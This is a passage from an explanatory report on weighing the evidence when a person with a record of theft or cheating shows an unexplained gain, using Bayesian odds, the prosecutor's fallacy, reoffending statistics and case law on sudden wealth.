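# Judging a sudden unexplained gain by someone with a record of theft or cheating

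## The question and the arithmetic behind it

People with a record of theft or cheating sometimes start doing much better, in money, results or position, and those around them cannot see why. Employers, auditors, tournament officials and relatives then have to decide how strongly to suspect that the person has stolen or cheated again. This is one case of the general problem of weighing evidence. Most of the tools for it come from statisticians and lawyers who studied how much weight a court should give to a blood match or a run of coincidences.

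Suppose a shop worker was convicted three years ago of stealing from a till. A colleague now sees the worker driving a $12,000 car that the worker's wage does not explain, and nobody has reported a loss. How probable is it that the worker has been stealing again and bought the car with the money?

In this report, the worker's *record* is what others know of earlier theft, fraud or cheating, whether it ended in a conviction, a disciplinary penalty or just an admission. The *gain* is the improvement that the observer can see but cannot explain. *Present wrongdoing* is the hypothesis that new theft or cheating produced this gain. An *innocent explanation* is any other cause, including causes that nobody has thought of. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "innocent", so if the worker paid for the car with undeclared cash from a weekend job, the explanation would count as innocent even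 though the worker broke tax rules.

### Character, known losses and the car

The question about the car is easily confused with the question of whether the worker is a dishonest person, which concerns what he or she would do across many situations. A judgment about character can inform the answer about the car but cannot replace it, because a thoroughly dishonest worker may have inherited the car, and a largely reformed one may have stolen from the till during a single month.

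There may have been no theft at all here, so the question differs from finding out who caused a known loss. If the shop's books were $12,000 short, an investigator would start from the shortage and suspect everyone with access to the money. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), which gives guidance on cases where nurses or doctors are suspected of killing patients, describes the same double uncertainty about whether there was a crime and who committed it. In most murder trials it is clear that someone was killed and the doubt is over who did it, but in these medical cases the deaths may have had natural causes. The absence of a reported loss is only mildly reassuring, because fraud can go unnoticed for months. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey of cases its respondents had investigated, frauds by ordinary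 employees ran for a median of eight months.

In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) argue that an old burglary conviction supports the hypothesis that a suspect commits burglaries at some time or other, but not the hypothesis that he committed the one on trial. They dispute the calculation that if prior offenders commit 80% of local burglaries and make up 1% of the population, a prior conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by about 80. They object that the 80% is an average over very different burglaries, and that nobody knows the figure for burglaries like the one in court.

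That is a fair warning about averages, but the conclusion goes further than their own illustration supports. In it, prior offenders commit about 74% of all burglaries but only 40% of the daytime ones in wealthy areas. Because prior offenders are 1% of the population, a record still multiplies the odds of guilt by 40 for those daytime burglaries. The objection also applies less to the shop worker, because nobody has charged the worker with a particular theft. The question is whether the worker has recently stolen enough to buy the car, which is close to the general hypothesis that Di Bello and colleagues agree a record can support.

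### Counting workers

A *base rate* is how common something is in a stated group over a stated period. The *reference class* is the group whose base rate one applies to the person. That base rate gives the *starting probability*, which is the probability of present wrongdoing before considering the gain. (Statisticians call this the "prior", which could be confused with prior convictions here.) The *updated probability* is the probability of wrongdoing after considering the evidence.

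The easiest way from one to the other is to count people. Imagine 10,000 shop workers, each with a conviction for theft about three years old. Every input from here on is an assumption:

- 500 of them, or 5%, are currently stealing enough to pay for something like the car. Whether 5% is reasonable depends on the evidence about reoffending.
- 200 of those 500, or 40%, show a visible gain as a result.
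- Of the 9,500 who are not stealing on that scale, 475, or 5%, also turn up with something their wage does not explain. They had a loan, a legacy, a new partner with money, a second job.

An observer of the whole group would see 675 workers with an unexplained gain. 200 of these gains came from stealing, so the updated probability of theft is 200/675, or about 30%.

Now run the same count for 10,000 shop workers without a record, and suppose that only 50 of them are stealing on that scale.

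| | With a record | Without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stealing enough | 500 | 50 |
| Stealing, with a visible gain | 200 | 20 |
| Not stealing enough | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Not stealing enough, with a visible gain | 475 | about 498 |
| Updated probability of present wrongdoing | about 30% | about 4% |

The car and the wage are the same in both columns, but the probability of theft is between seven and eight times higher in the column with the conviction. An observer who ignores the conviction out of fairness may have good moral reasons but will be less accurate.

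Still, the worker with the record is more likely innocent than guilty, by 475 to 200. An unexplained car is eight times as common among the thieves as among the others, but there are nineteen times as many of the others, so most of the unexplained cars belong to them.

The 40% has some outside support, since ACFE found that 39% of the fraudsters in its cases were living beyond their means. That figure covers only discovered frauds. If conspicuous spending helps to expose fraudsters, the share among all of them, caught and uncaught, is lower. The answer depends just as much on the 5% for honest workers, which has no comparable support because a sample of fraud cases can't show how many honest employees seem to live beyond their means.

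### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The count is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Its odds form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets it out for legal evidence, is short. In the terms used here:

**updated odds = likelihood ratio × starting odds**

or, with W for present wrongdoing and G for the gain,

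P(W given G) / P(not W given G) = [P(G given W) / P(G given not W)] × [P(W) / P(not W)].

The middle term, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of the evidence if there is present wrongdoing divided by its probability if there is none. For the car, it is 40% divided by 5%, which is 8. The starting odds are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 8 gives updated odds of 8 to 19, and 8/(8 + 19) is the same 30% as before. For a worker without a record, the starting odds are 1 to 199, the updated odds are 8 to 199, and the probability is 4%.

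Odds can validly be converted into a probability only if the two hypotheses together cover every possibility, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. "Present wrongdoing" and "no present wrongdoing" meet this condition. Comparing only theft with an inheritance gives the odds between those two explanations but not the probability of either, because the gain could have another source.

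The record can be counted in the starting odds or as evidence, but only once. In *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, Boonstra and Meester (2025) apply Bayes' rule to accusations of secret signalling in bridge and baseball, and they call the line between background and evidence to some extent arbitrary. In the shop case, one can begin with the odds for workers without a record, 1 to 199, and treat the conviction as evidence that multiplies them by about 10.5. The car then multiplies them by 8, and the result is 8 to 19 again. Boonstra and Meester also point out that a starting probability of exactly zero is useless because no evidence could move it, so they would express the presumption of innocence as a very small number instead.

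Counting and multiplying odds give the same answer, but people do not find them equally easy. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students a problem about a virus test with a likelihood ratio of about 8, as in the car example. With whole-number counts, 36% of the students got the right answer, compared with 22% using odds. But when a second positive test followed the first, 11% succeeded with odds and 5% with counts. So odds are more useful when there is more than one piece of evidence to combine.

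None of these success rates is high, and other results are worse. In the three studies in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, between 14% and 17% of participants solved such problems, even when the information was given as counts. So an observer's unaided feeling about how suspicious the car is deserves little trust.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The chance that this worker is innocent is about 70%, because 475 of the 675 workers with an unexplained gain like this one are not stealing. The same 475 workers make up 5% of the 9,500 who are not stealing, so 5% is the chance that an honest worker has such a gain. That figure is easily mistaken for the chance that a worker with such a gain is honest, which would wrongly imply a 95% chance that stolen money paid for the car.

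The *prosecutor's fallacy* is mistaking the chance of the evidence if the person is innocent for the chance that the person is innocent given the evidence. Thompson and Schumann named it in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). An experienced prosecutor had insisted to one of them that if a defendant shares the culprit's blood type, and 10% of people have that type, the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. They replied with the example of a population where every lawyer owns a briefcase, as does one person in ten overall. By the prosecutor's method, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, which is absurd because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers.

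They also tested how easily the error arises. In one experiment, 144 undergraduates read about a robbery suspect whose hair matched a hair in the robber's mask, a match that 2% of people would share. Some read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect were innocent, and 22% of these put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, as the fallacy predicts. Others read the same information in a different form, that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, and only 4% of them gave that answer. By analogy, people are prone to the error when they read that "an honest worker would hardly ever have a car like that" and mostly avoid it when they read that "475 honest workers in this group have one."

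People who have learned about likelihood ratios can commit a second version of the fallacy. The car is eight times as probable if the worker is stealing, so they conclude that the odds of stealing are eight to one, or 89%. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, describes this as mistaking the likelihood ratio for the updated odds, which assumes even starting odds. In her example, a murder case with altered details, a zip pull found in the defendant's garden was consistent with the victim's jacket. She puts the likelihood ratio at 101, using an admitted guess about how many other zip pulls were around, and the starting odds that this one came from the jacket at 1 to 505 million. The updated odds are about 1 to 5 million. The shop worker's starting odds of 1 to 19 are far less extreme, but ignoring them still raises the answer from 30% to 89%.

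The car raised the probability of theft substantially, from 5% to 30%. The worker's defender makes the opposite error by saying the car means nothing because 475 honest workers also have unexplained gains. Thompson and Schumann call this the defense attorney's fallacy, and people may be more prone to it than to the prosecutor's error. In their second experiment, 50 of 73 students judged an argument of this kind correct, while 21 accepted the prosecutor's version.

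Both errors come from using one number when the answer depends on more than one. A gain can be rare among honest people and still be no evidence of theft, if it is just as rare among thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prosecutor who shows that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse rock back and forth. If 3% of abused children rock too, the rocking is no evidence of abuse. Similarly, if thieves hid their money so well that only 5% of them showed a gain, the likelihood ratio for the car would be 1 and the probability of theft would stay at 5%.

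A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician testified that two natural cot deaths in such a family had a chance of 1 in 73 million. An appeal court later overturned the conviction. The figure was unsound because it treated the deaths as independent. Even if it had been right, it needed to be compared with the chance of a mother killing two of her babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts that chance at 1 in 100 million, using rough inputs chosen only for illustration. On these figures, two natural deaths are somewhat more likely than two murders.

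### Does a record change how often honest gains happen?

The table assumes, for convenience, that honest workers show an unexplained gain 5% of the time whether or not they have a record, so the likelihood ratio is 8 in both columns and the record affects only the starting odds. There is no strong reason to think this is exactly true. Honest workers with a record may show such gains more or less often than those without one.

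A conviction often leaves a person without savings, a steady job or a car, so someone rebuilding afterwards may make frequent, visible gains. A year of regular wages, paying off a fine or a parent's renewed willingness to lend can each produce a change that looks sudden from outside. If honest workers with a record show such gains 10% of the time, the updated probability drops to about 17%. But a record can also shut people out of good jobs and cheap credit, leaving them fewer honest ways to get $12,000. If honest workers with a record show such gains only 2% of the time, the probability rises to about 51%.

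Both things can be true of the same worker, and which matters more probably depends on the gain. Rebuilding could well explain a used car bought with a family loan. It is a less plausible explanation for a sudden promotion to a job handling cash, since a theft conviction tends to rule out such jobs. A record may also change the 40% figure for thieves. A worker whose spending exposed the first theft has a reason to hide the proceeds of the next one, which would make a visible car weaker evidence than the table implies.

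## What a record of theft or cheating says about the present

The shop example assumed that 5% of workers with a three-year-old theft conviction are currently stealing enough to buy a $12,000 car. Official statistics can't confirm this directly, because they count only proven offences and so miss workers who are getting away with theft. But they do narrow the range of plausible figures a good deal if we take into account whom they cover and over what period.

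### Where a starting probability can come from

Courts that reason with probabilities also need a starting probability of guilt. In *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues compared three proposals. The first divides 1 by the population of the country where the crime took place. The second counts only the people who had the same opportunity as the suspect. If N people could as easily have been at the scene and n of them were, the suspect has an n/N chance of having been there and, if there, a 1/n chance of being the culprit. Multiplying these gives 1/N. The third is a legal norm that gives every suspect a probability of 1 in 100, which van Leeuwen and colleagues call essentially arbitrary.

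They tested these in 1,000 runs of a computer simulation in which one of 200 people stole a wallet. Every run used the same kinds of evidence, such as whether the suspect had the wallet or appeared on camera at the scene, and a suspect counted as guilty if the probability of guilt was above 95%. With the opportunity method, the thief passed that threshold in 489 runs and an innocent bystander did in two. With the 1 in 100 rule, the thief passed it in only 13. The starting probability can therefore change the verdict even when the evidence is the same.

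None of the three methods suits the shop worker's case. The population and opportunity methods both assume that a theft has happened, which nobody knows here. The 1 in 100 rule avoids that assumption, but it gives a convicted thief and a person with no record the same starting probability. The remaining option is to find a suitable reference class and its base rate of theft over some period, such as a year.

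The group must not be one whose members were selected because they were already under suspicion. Dutch courts convict about 90% of defendants, and van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that a trial starting from a 90% probability of guilt would need very little further evidence to convict. Prosecutors already had evidence against those defendants when they charged them. Starting from the guilt rate among employees whom auditors have investigated would be the same mistake, since the worker with the car is not yet one of them.

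### Official reoffending figures

In England and Wales, 59.7% of adults whose original offence was theft committed a *proven reoffence* within a year, the highest rate for any type of offence, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Proven reoffending statistics* (2026). The rate for all adult offenders was 28.8%. Both figures cover adults who left custody, received a non-custodial conviction or accepted a caution during a three-month period in early 2024. A proven reoffence is an offence committed in the following year that leads to a conviction or caution within that year or the six months after it. The overall adult rate was little changed at 29.7% in the ministry's *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026).

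People convicted of fraud are much less likely to reoffend. The Ministry of Justice's *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period* followed offenders from 2016–17 for seven years. Among adult fraud offenders, 19.6% reoffended within one year and 37.5% within seven. No other type of offence had a lower seven-year rate.

The 59.7% includes thieves who committed any kind of new offence within a year, such as an assault, and not only those who stole again. In the early 2024 cohort, theft made up 41.1% of adults' proven reoffences. This is a share of offences rather than people, so a small number of very active offenders weigh heavily in it. Over the seven years of the follow-up analysis, 12% of reoffenders committed 47% of all reoffences.

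American statistics often count arrests instead of convictions. LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021) quotes the US Bureau of Justice Statistics on people who left state prisons in 2012. Police arrested 62% of them within three years and 71% within five. In the 21 states with data on returns to prison, 39% had gone back within three years, some for breaking the terms of parole or probation. These rates can't be compared with the English ones, which include people who received only a caution.

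Arrest figures include some innocent people, and conviction figures leave out guilty people whose cases fail for lack of proof. Both miss thieves who are never caught, and both depend on how fast the justice system works. The Ministry of Justice warns that when courts are slow, some convictions come too late to count, and that when courts speed up, the reoffending rate may rise. The reoffending rate for theft rose by 5.8 percentage points in a year while the courts were recovering from the pandemic, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from more stealing.

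### From several years to one

The car appeared recently, so a five-year or seven-year figure covers too long a period. Suppose 40% of a group reoffend within five years. Dividing by five gives 8% a year, which is a little too low, because people who have already reoffended cannot do so for the first time later on. If the yearly risk is a constant r, the share who get through five years without reoffending is (1 − r)⁵. That share is 60%, so

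r = 1 − 0.6^(1/5) ≈ 0.097,

or about 9.7% a year.

This conversion is wrong because the risk isn't constant. The table uses the seven-year figures for adults. The middle column comes from the Ministry of Justice, and the last column is calculated from it. In the fourth year, for example, 3.4% of the original group reoffended for the first time. Dividing that by the 57.5% who had not reoffended before gives 5.9%.

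| Year after conviction, caution or release | Reoffended by the end of that year | Risk in that year for those still clean at its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 48.4% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 50.4% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 52.0% | 3.2% |

Spreading the 52% evenly over seven years would give a risk of 10% for every year, which is about a third of the real risk in the first year and three times that in the seventh. For the shop worker, who is now in the fourth year, it would be about 70% too high. The later risks in the table may be somewhat too low because pandemic court closures delayed many cases, but the delays could hardly account for a fall this steep.

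The risk of reoffending keeps falling after seven years. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) cites data on 962 people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey, in 1976 and 1977. Of those who stayed free of crime for ten years, 3.3% had a new conviction in the next ten, or about a third of one percent a year.

Blumstein and Nakamura defined two points at which an old record might stop being informative. The first is when the person's risk of arrest has fallen to that of the general population of the same age. The second comes later, when the risk is close enough to that of people who have never been arrested. They estimated both from the records of people whose first adult arrest was in New York State in 1980, at age 16, 18 or 20. The National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment* (2011) reports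 their view that an employer should disregard the record once the person reaches the first point.

That may be a good hiring policy, but it is a lenient standard for the question about the car. The general population includes people with several arrests, so someone can match its average risk and still be riskier than a colleague who has none. A comparison with people who were never arrested is more relevant. Earlier work by Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway, which Blumstein and Nakamura summarise, found that the two groups' risks converge after a substantial time. The exact number of years is harder to apply here, because the New York sample consisted of very young people and its detailed estimates were for robbery, burglary and aggravated assault. The risk for a fifty-year-old bookkeeper who once forged invoices may change differently over time.

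### Why the risk falls

The average risk in the table would fall even if nobody changed, because the riskiest people reoffend early and drop out of the group that is still clean. Some people probably also become more honest over time.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people with a conviction, half have a 40% risk of reoffending each year and half have a 2% risk. The average risk in the first year is 21%. After three years, about 11 of the high-risk people and 47 of the low-risk people have not reoffended, so the average risk among them in the fourth year is about 9%. By the eighth year, the average among those who still have not reoffended is about 3%, even though each person's own risk has not changed.

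MacLeod, Grove and Farrington found evidence for such a mixture in *Explaining Criminal Careers*. They could describe the careers of about 100,000 serious offenders in Britain with a low-risk and a high-risk category, which differ in how likely offenders are to be convicted again. They also found that offending declines with age mainly because people stop altogether, not because a fixed set of offenders slows down.

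How much credit to give someone for clean years depends on what else is known about them. If little else is known, three clean years are strong evidence that the person belongs to the low-risk group. If the person was obviously low-risk from the start, say because they committed a single impulsive theft at a bad time, the clean years add less because they were expected anyway. In both cases, "clean" means only that nobody has proved anything, so an employee who has been secretly stealing for two of those years looks just as clean.

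### When the reference classes disagree

The worker belongs to several groups with very different reoffending rates. In Ministry of Justice figures, 59.7% of adults with a theft conviction reoffend within a year. But this conviction may have been for the worker's first offence of any kind, and in the same figures only 7.4% of adults with no previous offences reoffended, compared with 48.3% of those with eleven or more. The worker also has a job, and in the Ministry's *Proven reoffending statistics* (2025), 19.9% of people who were in work six weeks after leaving custody reoffended, compared with 34.6% of those who were unemployed.

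Age makes less difference than one might expect. Crime in general peaks in the late teens and early twenties, but among adults who already have a conviction or caution, the reoffending rate in the 2026 figures was highest at ages 35 to 39 and declined only after that. Being 36 is therefore not a good reason to assume that a worker with a record has outgrown crime.

No single class is correct. A narrower class resembles the person more closely but contains fewer people, and the narrowest contains only that person, so it has no useful rate. It makes sense to prioritize features that the observer knows for certain and that change the rate a lot. Here those features are the number of previous offences, which changes the rate more than sixfold, and the years since the last offence, which change it nearly fivefold by the fourth year. Employment changes it less than twofold, and the people in work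 probably differed from the others in ways unrelated to the job.

The official figures average over people who have an opportunity to steal or cheat and people who don't, so a person's present opportunity needs to be considered separately. A job may make crime in general less likely but give the worker access to a till. A bookkeeper convicted of fraud who now drives a van has no invoices to forge, so the conviction is little evidence that the money came from forging them. It may still be relevant to whether the money came from another crime, such as selling stolen goods from the van.

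If the statistics do not cover a combination of features, it may still be possible to estimate a range. The worker is a first offender and also a thief. If the type of offence made no difference among first offenders, the one-year reoffending rate would be 7.4%. The odds of reoffending for convicted thieves are about 3.7 times those for adult offenders as a whole, and multiplying the odds for first offenders by the same amount gives a rate of about 23%. This is probably too high, because the rate for theft presumably owes a lot to thieves with long records, and the worker has no earlier convictions. The rate is therefore likely to be between 7.4% and 23%. There is no need to narrow a range like this if both ends would lead to the same response.

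Criminal statistics do not cover cheating in exams or games. The same steps apply to a record of that kind, but the figures have to come from the body that imposed the penalty. The figures needed are how many people that body penalised, how many of them it penalised again and how soon. The reoffending rate for convicted thieves is a poor substitute, because a student who cheated in one exam at nineteen has little in common with them and may never sit another exam.

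### An estimate for the shop worker

These pieces give a rough starting probability for the worker, though three of the five steps below need a guess.

| Step | Low | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven reoffence of any kind in the first year | 7.4% | 23% | Official rates, as above |
| The same in the fourth year | 1.5% | 4.7% | The overall risk fell to about a fifth |
| Theft only | 0.8% | 2.3% | Guess that half of these people steal |
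| Including theft that nobody proves | 4% | 12% | Guess that one thief in five ends up with a conviction |
| Theft large enough to pay for the car | 1.3% | 4% | Guess that one thief in three takes that much |

The guess that half of them steal is set a little above theft's 41.1% share of all adult reoffences because the worker's earlier offence was theft. The ACFE survey gives some support to the figure of one in five thefts leading to a conviction. Victim organisations referred 54% of the frauds in the survey to the police, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction, so about 39% of the discovered frauds ended in one. If employers discover only half of all thefts, the share drops to about a fifth. The survey asked each investigator for the largest recent case, and employers may well report small thefts less often, so the true share could be lower.

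The fourth-year step is also uncertain. The overall risk falls to a fifth partly because high-risk people drop out. First offenders may be a more uniform group, so their risk may fall less.

The 5% in the shop example is a little above this range. Doubling any one of the guessed multipliers would extend the range to include it, so 5% is a usable round number, but it errs on the side of suspicion. A figure of 20% or 30% would be much harder to defend for a first offender with three clean years. That is roughly what you would get by applying a headline reoffending rate to the worker without adjustment.

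### Most fraudsters have no record

Another set of figures seems to show that a record hardly matters. In the ACFE's 2,402 cases of workplace fraud, 88% of the perpetrators had no known fraud charges. Another 6% had been charged but not convicted, and 4% had a fraud conviction. ACFE reasonably concludes that background checks alone would not have prevented most of these frauds.

It does not follow that a conviction tells an employer nothing about the person who has one. Most fraudsters lack a conviction for the same reason that most left-handed fraudsters or tall fraudsters lack one, which is that convictions for fraud are rare. What matters is whether they are rarer still among honest workers in similar jobs. As evidence of present fraud, a conviction has the likelihood ratio

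4% / (share of comparable honest workers with a fraud conviction).

The ratio is 8 if 0.5% of honest workers have a fraud conviction, and 4 if 1% do. The record would be uninformative only if 4% did.

To see how this fits with the 88%, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 workers are committing fraud and 1% of the honest ones have a conviction. Then 40 fraudsters and 990 honest workers have a conviction. The rate of fraud is 40 in 1,030, or 3.9%, among workers with a conviction and just under 1% among the rest. Workers with a conviction are about four times as likely to be committing fraud, yet 960 of the 1,000 fraudsters don't have one. An employer who checks for convictions and finds none learns almost nothing, since the probability of fraud only falls from 1% to 0.97%.

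ACFE's sample can't show what share of honest workers have a fraud conviction, so the ratios of 4 and 8 are illustrations. The honest workers also have to be comparable to the dishonest ones. Many employers turn away applicants with a fraud conviction, which lowers the share with convictions among both their honest and dishonest staff. Comparing dishonest staff with the whole adult population would therefore make a conviction look less informative than it is.

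Workplace penalties are a more common kind of record. About 14% of the perpetrators in ACFE's data had already been fired or otherwise punished at work for fraud. In roughly two thirds of those cases, the earlier penalty came at least in part from the organisation they went on to defraud. So the victim had already punished about one fraudster in eleven for fraud, then kept or rehired them. Again, these figures mean little unless we know how many honest employees have had such a penalty. If 2% have, the likelihood ratio is 7.

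### Comparative propensity

Redmayne (2002), in *The Relevance of Bad Character*, tried to measure the weight of a record more directly. He calculated *comparative propensity*, which is how often people with previous convictions commit a given offence divided by how often the general population does over the same period. He used reconvictions within two years among people who left prison in England and Wales in 1995. For those with a previous conviction of any kind, the figure was 22 for theft and handling stolen goods and 19 for fraud and forgery. The figures were even higher when the earlier offence was of the same type as the new one.

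If the offence is rare, comparative propensity is nearly the same thing as the likelihood ratio of the record. With R for having a record and T for committing the theft, Bayes' theorem gives

P(R given T) / P(R) = P(T given R) / P(T).

The right-hand side is comparative propensity. The left-hand side is close to the likelihood ratio, because when thieves are few, the proportion of innocent people who have a record is close to the proportion of all people who do. On Redmayne's figures, a record would therefore multiply the odds of theft by about 20.

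One objection is that police watch known offenders more closely, which would inflate their reconviction rate. Redmayne replied that DNA from a crime scene had a 40% chance of matching a profile on the national database, even though the database was still new. He inferred that police were not overlooking a large share of offenders. His reply is reasonable for burglary but weaker for offences such as stealing from a till, which seldom leave DNA to find.

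Robinson (2020), in *Incorporating implicit knowledge into the Bayesian model of prior conviction evidence*, thinks that Redmayne and these critics make the same error. The model uses general population statistics for the chance that an innocent person has a record, and it treats the evidence behind the starting odds as unknown. But a defendant was brought to court for some reason, not drawn at random from the population, and Robinson argues that the value of the record can't be worked out without knowing that reason. He thinks repairing the model would require assumptions about the typical case that conflict with the presumption of innocence.

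How much a past conviction counts as evidence depends on why the person came under suspicion. Suppose $12,000 is missing from a shop's safe, and 1 in 50 of the shop's honest workers has a conviction. If the manager suspects someone because the rota put that person alone with the safe, an innocent suspect would have a conviction only about 1 time in 50, so finding one is strong evidence of guilt. If the manager instead started with a list of staff who have convictions, every suspect has one, guilty or not. The manager has then already used the conviction to pick the suspect, and multiplying the odds of guilt by 20 afterwards would count it twice.

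Hunt (2022), in *A critique of the literature on past convictions and the probability of guilt*, dismisses much of Robinson's critique. He upholds recent arguments for potentially relaxing the rules that keep past convictions out of trials. But he finds flaws and limitations in Redmayne's later book, *Character in the Criminal Trial* (2015), and in Hamer's *The significant probative value of tendency evidence* (2019), and he asks for more data. Robinson concludes that the models are unsound, which is different from saying that convictions carry no weight.

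Robinson seems right that there is no standard multiplier for people with a record, because the multiplier depends on how the person came under suspicion. This is less of a problem for a starting probability for the shop worker than for a calculation about a defendant. Before the colleague noticed the car, there was no missing money and no list of suspects. The worker was one of many people with an old theft conviction, so general statistics about such people are the right place to start.

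Redmayne's figure of 22 still needs adjusting, because it describes the first two years after prison, when the risk is highest. In the Ministry of Justice's seven-year data, 37.5% of adults reoffended in the first two years. Of those who did not reoffend for three years, about 10% did so in the next two, a little over a quarter of the earlier rate. Reducing 22 in the same proportion gives about 6, which is between the 4 and 8 in the ACFE illustration. If 0.5% of workers without a record are stealing on the scale of the car, as the shop example assumed, a multiplier of 6 means there is about a 3% chance that this worker is.

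## Checking that there is a gain to explain

The likelihood ratio of 8 for the car is based on the assumption that the car is a gain. The colleague saw the car and knew roughly what the job pays, but could only guess at the worker's savings and debts. A worker who had saved $335 a month since the conviction three years ago would have $12,000 by now. One who bought the car with a five-year loan at 8% interest would be paying about $243 a month. In either case, the worker's income may not have changed.

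A gain is the difference between the present and an earlier *baseline*. Observers usually see the present but estimate the baseline, so an estimate that is $5,000 too low makes the gain look $5,000 too large. The baseline is worth checking first, because the check is often easy and sometimes settles the question.

### Sudden wealth in theft trials

In *People v. Kelly*, McFarland (1901), writing for the California Supreme Court, set out the basic rule on when a jury may hear that a defendant came into money. Kelly was appealing a theft conviction, and a witness had seen him with considerable money after the theft. McFarland wrote that a defendant's wealth or poverty is generally not admissible as evidence, but that money is admissible when it appears suddenly, right after a theft, in the hands of someone who was previously poor.

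Wilkie (1971) quotes a fuller version from a legal encyclopedia in *State v. Heidelbach*, a Wisconsin burglary appeal. Prosecutors who cannot trace the money to the theft usually have to show that the defendant was poor just before the theft and suddenly had money at about the time it happened.

The timing of a gain can matter a great deal. Suppose an honest person has one visible windfall every ten years, at a random moment. The chance that it falls in a particular year is about 10%, but the chance that it falls in the two weeks after a particular theft is about 0.4%. If half of the thieves who show a gain within a year of the theft do so in the first two weeks, a gain in those two weeks has a likelihood ratio 13 times as high as a gain known only to have come within the year.

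Heidelbach paid cash for an aircraft shortly after the burglary. His income over the previous six months was about $6,000, less than his cash spending in the period the court examined, and he left his job at about the time of the burglary. He had also borrowed $3,000 from his father-in-law. The aircraft had been available for two weeks before he bought it, which suggests that he did not have the money at first. If the loan came through during those two weeks, it would explain the delay just as well. But $3,000 was only part of what he spent, and the prosecution had other evidence, including pieces of a lockbox from the stolen safe.

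Courts disagreed on whether prosecutors must show that the defendant had been poor beforehand. According to Wilkie, most courts seemed to require proof either of earlier poverty or of where the money came from. Others, including courts in Idaho, Michigan and Washington, let the jury hear about the spending and decide how much weight to give it. Wisconsin joined them. Wilkie noted that the proof of poverty was often very slight in practice, and that prosecutors who offered no background at all would be unlikely to win anyway.

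The stricter courts have the better statistical argument, since a large sum is not evidence of a gain until we know that it is new. But they need a financial baseline, and "poverty" is the wrong word for that. Heidelbach's income of $1,000 a month in 1966 was hardly poverty, and the figures counted against him because his spending had exceeded it. In *People v. Potts*, the defendant was on trial for robbing and murdering an elderly couple. Three days before the killings he had told a liquor store that he would pay his $140 debt early the next week, and on the day of the killings he told a friend that he had no money. Cantil-Sakauye (2019), then California's chief justice, wrote that this evidence gave "a baseline of his finances" and showed that he expected to have more money soon, so it did not matter merely because he was poor. The distinction is important because a rule that treats poverty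 as a motive for theft falls hardest on poor defendants, a concern that the Michigan Supreme Court also mentions in *People v. Henderson*.

The best baseline is a record kept at the time. One example is the bank balance of a farmer on trial over two illegal stills in *United States v. Jackskion* (Patterson, 1939). His balance had averaged between $500 and $1,000 for years, then grew to $8,000 in about a year. Tax investigators use the net worth method to extend this comparison to everything a person owns and owes.

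The baseline was more of a guess in *Commonwealth v. Mulrey* (1898). Mulrey, a clerk who reported how many horses, wagons and men the city of Boston had hired, earned $1,200 a year. Prosecutors charged that he and a contractor had billed the city for teams the contractor never supplied. During the months of those payments, Mulrey banked far more than his salary could account for. Holmes accepted that Mulrey might have had a private fortune but thought it improbable for someone doing that job for that pay. He also accepted that the deposits did not prove a crime, because such evidence might be "colorless if it stood alone" but look different beside other facts, and the prosecution had independent evidence of the fraud.

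"Colorless" is a little too strong, because the deposits alone would have raised the odds of fraud, though from a low starting point.

The rule can't be fully applied to the shop worker, because there is no known theft for the car to follow. The nearest substitute is a change in opportunity. A car that appeared a month after the worker began closing the shop alone is more suspicious than one that appeared a year before. This is still much weaker evidence than a gain soon after a known theft, since closing up may well come with longer hours and better pay.

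### Could the theft have paid for it?

A real gain may be larger or smaller than the suspected wrongdoing would produce. In *Williams v. United States* (1897), an immigration inspector in San Francisco stood trial for extorting $100 from one person and $85 from another. The prosecution showed the jury bank books with $4,750 in deposits, mostly in his wife's name. Justice Harlan, writing for the US Supreme Court, held that the jury should not have seen the bank books. No deposit matched either sum, and the evidence could lead jurors to reason that a man with more money than he could honestly have earned must have taken these two payments.

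Patterson later treated that decision as a ruling on its own facts. As a matter of probability, the deposits were surely some evidence that the inspector took bribes, though very little evidence that he took those two bribes. The amounts still have to fit in the shop worker's case, even though the question there isn't whether the worker took a particular $100.

If the shop's cash and stock checks would catch any shortage above $20 a week, three years of unnoticed theft would come to at most about $3,100, which is not enough to buy the car. If the checks are loose, $12,000 is not an unusual amount for an employee to steal. In ACFE's survey, a quarter of the frauds by ordinary employees cost the victim $10,000 or less, and half cost $52,000 or less. Those figures are probably too high, because the survey asked investigators for their largest recent case.

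A thief may also gain less than the victim loses. Before the murders, Potts stole a ring from another client and pawned it for $100. An appraiser later valued it at $3,500. At that rate, a thief would have to steal $420,000 worth of goods to buy a $12,000 car, so theft of cash is a more plausible suspicion.

### Fraudsters who live beyond their means

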